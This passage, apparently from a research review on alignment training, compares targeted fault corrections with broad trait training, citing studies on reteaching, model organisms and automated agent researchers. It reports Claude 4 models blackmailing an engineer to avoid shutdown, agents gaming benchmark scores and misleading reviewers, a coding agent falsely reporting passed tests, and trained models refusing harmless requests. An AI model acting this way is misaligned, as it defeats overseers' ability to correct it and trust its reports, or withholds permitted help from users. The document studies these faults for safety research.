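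The main test of broad misalignment used only eight prompts with 100 answers each, so it has the same weakness as 16 attempts from one prefix. He and colleagues therefore repeated it with 48 new prompts. After 18,000 reteaching examples, misalignment was 10.4% with SFT, 5.9% with warm-up and GRPO, and 2.0% with warm-up and PEARL. They also tested a supervised method that trained on the saved failures followed by a fixed recovery. On these prompts, it had the lowest rate straight after the correction, 1.2%, and the highest after reteaching, 12.5%. A good result on the day of release is therefore weak evidence that a correction will last. Other judges also rated PEARL's answers as well aligned, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

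However, the cue-following experiment had no contrast cases. Every cue in training and testing named a wrong answer, so a model that had learned to reject whatever the cue suggested would have scored well. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk.

### Different results on Qwen3-4B

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO without a warm-up collapsed. Cue-following was 74.8% after the correction, slightly higher than before it, and accuracy on questions without cues fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. The faulty model followed the cue so often that too few groups contained a success for GRPO to reinforce. A warm-up reduced cue-following to 1.3%, but accuracy was still only 40.8%.

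PEARL didn't need the warm-up. Without it, cue-following fell to 1.6% and accuracy was 49.7%. Adding the warm-up reduced cue-following to 0.9% but lowered accuracy by about seven points.

Under heavy reteaching, the SFT correction lasted longer than the PEARL correction on this model. After 500 examples both models had a cue-following rate of about 7.5%, but after 2,000 the SFT model's rate was much lower than the PEARL model's. He et al. attribute this to SFT data that directly targeted the cue, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of data gave SFT no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. SFT is also worth trying for a narrow fault with an obvious trigger, since it is cheaper and sometimes lasts longer.

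### Planted and natural faults

Researchers plant faults because natural ones are hard to study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment occurs naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and other influences are difficult to control. When researchers plant a fault, they know what caused it and have the data to teach it again.

But planting a fault can also damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published model organisms and found that chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score, and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7%. The damage also affected how well one tool for reading a model's internal activity could find the planted behaviour. Something similar may have happened with GPT-OSS-20B. Planting the cue-following fault reduced its accuracy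 on questions without cues from 57.5% to 45.5%, and PEARL raised it to 58.7%. Most of that apparent gain came from repairing damage that a deployed model wouldn't have.

A natural fault may also be harder to separate from useful behaviour. The cue-following came from brief training on 2,000 examples just before the correction. A coding agent's false reports may have developed over months of training in which confident reports earned rewards along with good code. Removing them could do more harm to useful behaviour, and the next round of similar training could bring them back. A natural fault would also produce fewer failures to save. Fifty answers per prompt yield an average of 35 failures when the model fails 70% of the time, but only one failure for every two prompts when it fails 1% of the time.

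One result suggests that such corrections can also work on natural faults. GPT-OSS-20B followed cues 26.1% of the time before anyone planted the fault, and all three methods in the first table brought the rate well below that, so they must have removed some of the model's original tendency along with the planted one.

### Testing again after later training

Later training can reward the behaviour a correction was meant to remove. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement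 learning. By the end, the rates were about equal. Rewarding the models for following the rules on some of the prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%.

Khursheed and colleagues also review earlier work with mixed results. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities, but a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of some other alignment training. Their own experiment concerned a broad set of rules, and a narrow correction may behave differently. Nobody can yet reliably predict which corrections will survive later training.

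The developer should repeat the acceptance test after every later training stage, including stages that seem unrelated to the fault. For the coding agent, this means keeping the held-out cases, contrast cases and judge instructions unchanged, and comparing each new version with both the corrected one and the original. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, the new version may still look good compared with the original, which failed 30% of the time, but the next update could remove most of the remaining protection.

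Before release, the developer can also fine-tune a copy of the corrected model on the data planned for the next training stage to check whether the correction lasts. If the fault returns in the copy, they can mix some of the correction cases into that stage's data.

A stable failure rate also needs checking, because later training can change how a fault looks. When Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models and the original model went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating. After each training stage, people should therefore read some of the sessions that the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged.

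## Fixing failures one at a time or training general traits

The procedure described so far removes one fault at a time. Some researchers doubt this is the right way to fix most faults. They would rather train a model to be honest and careful in general, so that it also behaves well in situations nobody has tested.

When a developer corrects faults one at a time, they can measure each fault before and after training, get a result within days, and know which change to suspect if something else gets worse. It is much easier to check whether the coding agent's rate of false test reports has fallen than to establish that a model has become more honest in general. If a broad training run makes the model refuse harmless requests, finding which part of the training caused this may take a long time.

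The main objection to fixing failures one at a time is that it deals only with failures somebody has noticed. Corrections can also interfere with each other, as when one teaches an agent to admit uncertainty and another teaches it to stop asking needless questions. A correction may also remove a symptom without removing its cause. For example, an agent may make up test results because its training rewarded looking successful. A correction may stop this, but the agent may go on making up deployment results, which are harder to check. The developer would then have lost the easiest way to notice the problem.

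### Ten faults and 1,601 attempts to fix them

The strongest evidence for fixing failures separately comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, one fault at a time.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result where the other agents could read it. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark questions or training on answers written by a stronger model.

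Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closes:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so it is hard to score well by improving only one. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5%, but the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.05), or 20%. The best methods scored as follows.

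| Fault | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits with Petri, the trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every fault.

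The audits don't always show as large an improvement as the benchmarks. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. Dishonesty fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. Petri is a harsher test because its judge scores the worst moment in a conversation. But mid-ranked methods did about as well in the audits as the winners, scoring 2.5 for prompt injection and 5.4 for dishonesty. This suggests that much of the winners' extra improvement on the benchmarks had little effect elsewhere, at least for the two faults that Chen and colleagues checked this way.

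Optimizing a single benchmark was much worse. One team of agents worked only on Open Prompt Injection and closed 70.9% of its gap. On two other tests of the same fault, the resulting model closed 2.0% of the gap on one and got worse on the other (−11.9%). It improved greatly on a third, so the transfer was unpredictable. Three more teams each optimized one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning models showed almost no average change on the benchmarks they hadn't optimized. A developer who judges a correction by one test could therefore easily conclude that the model has improved more broadly than it has.

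The study is stronger evidence for fixing failures separately than for using reinforcement learning. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, because half an hour on one GPU is too short for it. Most used supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Many included features that a correction needs whatever the training method: 55% used closely matched pairs of examples, much like failure cases and contrast cases, and 63% used replay data or a KL penalty.

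Better data didn't make up for a weak training method. When Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy, the agents closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding one term that trained the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the figure was 26.4%. The comparison covered one fault, with one run per version, so the exact differences may not replicate.

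### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts on a noisy test. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

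In the experiment, each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. The researchers received $150 an hour. If a developer already has good tests for a fault, trying a hundred ways to fix it is now cheap.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But people still chose the faults and built the tests, and the single-benchmark results show how much that choice matters.

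Agents working towards a score can also cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

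### What the fixes cost

All ten reported models got worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten by chance. The model with the 96% improvement in reward hacking also lost 10 points on a set of school mathematics problems. The study's check on general ability missed these losses because it used so few questions that a drop of about 11 to 13 points could pass.

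Few developers could release a model with losses like these. Even A3's limit, a loss of no more than 1%, isn't safe if a developer makes many corrections in a row. Twenty corrections that each lose 1% would together lose about 18% (0.99²⁰ is 0.818), though each would have passed its own test. This is another reason to keep comparing new versions with the original model.

The number of possible interactions between corrections also grows quickly, from 45 pairs with ten corrections to 190 with twenty. Nobody is likely to test every pair, so it makes sense to rerun the tests for all earlier corrections after each new one.

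### Fixing ten failures together

Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid such conflicts by having agents work on ten failures at once. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B. Petri rated each submitted model on all ten failures using the same conversations. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, counting only the failures that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten that did. A method that closed half the gap on one failure and did nothing for the other nine would score 5%.

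Fixing one failure didn't have to make another worse. All ten failures improved in 116 of the 340 models scored in the GLM run and in 141 of the 227 in the Qwen run. But willingness to help with harmful requests got worse in 135 of the GLM submissions, though usually only slightly. The check for significant losses rejected only two submissions in the GLM run and none in the Qwen run.

The more serious conflict was with helpfulness. The best GLM model that passed every check scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0% and was safer on nine of the ten failures, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. This problem was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. A developer who hadn't measured refusals would have released the second model, believing it was more than twice as good. The coding agent could have the same problem, since it would never have to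 report on a difficult task if it declined them all.

In a further run, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, whereas the published recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Training on the 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

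The result is striking for so little data, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 also chose the winner by its audit score, which slightly inflates that score. Anthropic's full training had to cover far more than these ten failures. Still, the result weakens the claim that targeted fixes inevitably conflict. Developers can train several corrections together and reject any combination that makes something else worse.

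### Failures without a test

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the problem PEARL addresses. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one.

Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a test. The test would have to be realistic, bring out the behaviour reliably, and be hard for the model to recognise as a test. A3 already builds queries from a single example, but only for short conversations. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. Both ideas would shorten the time between a failure and its correction, but only prediction could help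 before anyone has seen the failure.

Another difficulty is that some failures take a long time to appear. With half an hour of training per attempt, five agents could make 480 attempts in 48 hours if they did nothing else. If it took two days of agentic work to see whether a fix had succeeded, they could make only five, and the quick search that produced these results would no longer be possible.

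### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

The best evidence for broad training comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with specific criteria for a good answer. In one, a user wants to brighten the status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change and says when to stop if something goes wrong.

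The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations. They compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on ordinary data alone. The trait data raised the score on new conversations of the same kind from 0.406 to 0.607. It also improved scores on 44 of 53 other tests, and the average change across all 53 was a gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

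Many of these tests had little obvious connection with the training. To check how far the effect could spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with trait data from health conversations only. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Nothing in the health conversations was about cheating in code, so this result directly counters the complaint that training can fix only the failures a developer has seen.

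The reward seems to have caused the improvement. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the researchers kept the full set of trait conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

The training also raised the share of everyday conversations in which the model refused from 1.5% to 2.7%. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be 120,000 more refusals, some of which may be justified. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the trained model still did better than the original on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases that neither refused. It improved on 14 of the 16 tests drawn from real traffic, but by an average of only 3.6 points. That is probably a better guide to what users would notice than the 9.1-point average across all the tests.

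Broad training can also leave much of a fault in place. A score of 0.400 for not cheating is nearly three times the baseline but still poor. A developer who needed to stop the coding agent's false reports would have reason to target them in training as well.

### Resistance to harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues then prompted both models to act as a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on five health and mental health tests fell by 0.251, compared with 0.119 for the model trained on traits. Both models responded equally well to a prompt asking for careful medical advice, so the trait training hadn't just made the model ignore instructions.

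They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much the scores fell.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but far less of the damage spread to its other behaviour. That containment would be valuable in a deployed model that customers fine-tune. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection. The experiment with prompts is more convincing because both of its models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning.

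### Why training on the test can mislead

Anthropic's work on blackmail by its models also supports broad training. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to fix this. They used three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

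The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

They achieved about the same improvement with a very different dataset one twenty-eighth the size. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model, which has no tools and is under no threat, gives advice. The model trained on this dataset also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misalignment.

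Kutasov and colleagues consider the narrow approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the dilemmas.

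The quality of the examples mattered as well as their breadth. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude was given the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and rewrote each response. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Broad training could therefore fail just because the example answers were mediocre.

These were mostly supervised experiments, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They think narrow training is sensible for a limited fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, but not when the test is a sample of a much wider problem. It would therefore suit the coding agent if the agent misreports only tests, but not if it misreports whatever it couldn't do.

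### How general is alignment?

The dispute depends partly on whether good behaviour comes from a few general tendencies or from many separate habits. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared alignment scores across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is higher than chance but so weak that a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another.

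Some tests are much more closely related. The score for beneficial traits correlated at 0.84 with a test of deception and 0.85 with one of factual accuracy. This suggests that honesty may transfer widely among tests that involve it, even if it does little for other faults. But correlations across released models don't show what happens when someone trains a particular trait, so the health-only experiment is better evidence of transfer.

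Broad training doesn't always transfer either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on models trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the final stages of training. The misaligned documents made the model worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document the model was trained on made no substantial difference.

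Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of constitutional training persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used environments that were also meant to make the model less harmful. The two companies also used different models and documents, so it is hard to know why one attempt worked and the other didn't.

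Anthropic's own results have been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for both approaches. A model trained not to misreport test results may still make false claims about deployments, and one trained for general honesty may still misreport test results. With either approach, the developer has to test the behaviour it cares about.

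### The symptom objection and the replies to it

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced training against the specific behaviours that had contributed to the break-in. Critics accept that this work is useful but think it doesn't fix the underlying fault, which was that the models went looking for ways to cheat. Developers will never find every loophole in their training environments, so a model that behaves well only when there are none will eventually misbehave.

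The critics also worry that a long series of penalties may teach a model to cheat only where nobody will notice, rather than that cheating is wrong. The experiments on o3, in which a model followed whatever it believed its grader wanted, make this a serious concern. Some critics would therefore give a model reasons for its rules, and values of its own that it wants to keep, before starting the reinforcement learning that makes it more capable.

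Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in training general traits, but it still had incidents in 2026. They stemmed from biased reasoning and recklessness, which Anthropic had already described in earlier models, so teaching Claude its principles had evidently not removed these faults. More targeted training on impossible tasks did help with the biased reasoning.

Another reply is that a model that protects its values is harder to correct if those values turn out to be wrong. The resistance to harmful training that Jagadeesh and colleagues found would then be a disadvantage. They warn about this and say researchers should study how to keep undesirable characters from becoming entrenched. A hidden fault that resists training may be more dangerous than a visible one that training can remove.

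It also isn't always clear what counts as a symptom. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's blackmail came from a faulty reward, from training in other skills, or from a gap in its safety training. They concluded that the gap was mainly responsible, because nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chats without tools. If so, adding the missing kinds of situation to the training treats the cause. ChatGPT's goblins, by contrast, came from a faulty reward, which more training cases would not have removed.

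The objection is therefore strongest when a developer starts training without investigating the cause. It is weaker when the developer has looked for a faulty reward, understands what the training lacked, and can show that related behaviour has improved without being trained directly. For the coding agent, that might include its reports on deployments, data analysis and web searches. If false test reports disappear but false deployment reports remain as common as before, the correction has probably fixed only one symptom.

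### Combining the two, and in what order

A developer can combine the two approaches in one training run. The trait conversations made up only 5% of OpenAI's training data, which leaves plenty of room for cases that target known faults. The joint runs by Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer can train against several failures at once without making any of them much worse, as long as it keeps checking for refusals.

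For a new model, it seems best to train general traits first and then correct the faults that remain. Trait training may reduce many faults at once, including some that nobody has noticed, which would leave fewer to correct separately. Corrections made last would also be followed by less training that could undo them. However, a narrow correction at the end could weaken the traits, so the developer should mix some of the trait conversations into it as replay data. None of these studies compared the two orders, so this recommendation is an inference from what each method does well.

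A model already in use may need the opposite order, with the specific failure fixed first. If a coding agent is telling thousands of programmers that broken code has passed its tests, the developer should correct the false reports without waiting for a new round of general training, then check whether the agent is dishonest in other ways. If it is, the next model's training should cover honesty in many settings as well as the test-report cases.

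Both approaches need tests that never guide the training. Once a developer has trained on cases like those in a test, a good score on that test is weaker evidence. The developer can hold back some audits from the start and use them only to compare finished versions. If one of those audits reveals a new fault and the developer trains on cases built from it, the audit is no longer an independent check for that fault, and someone has to build another.
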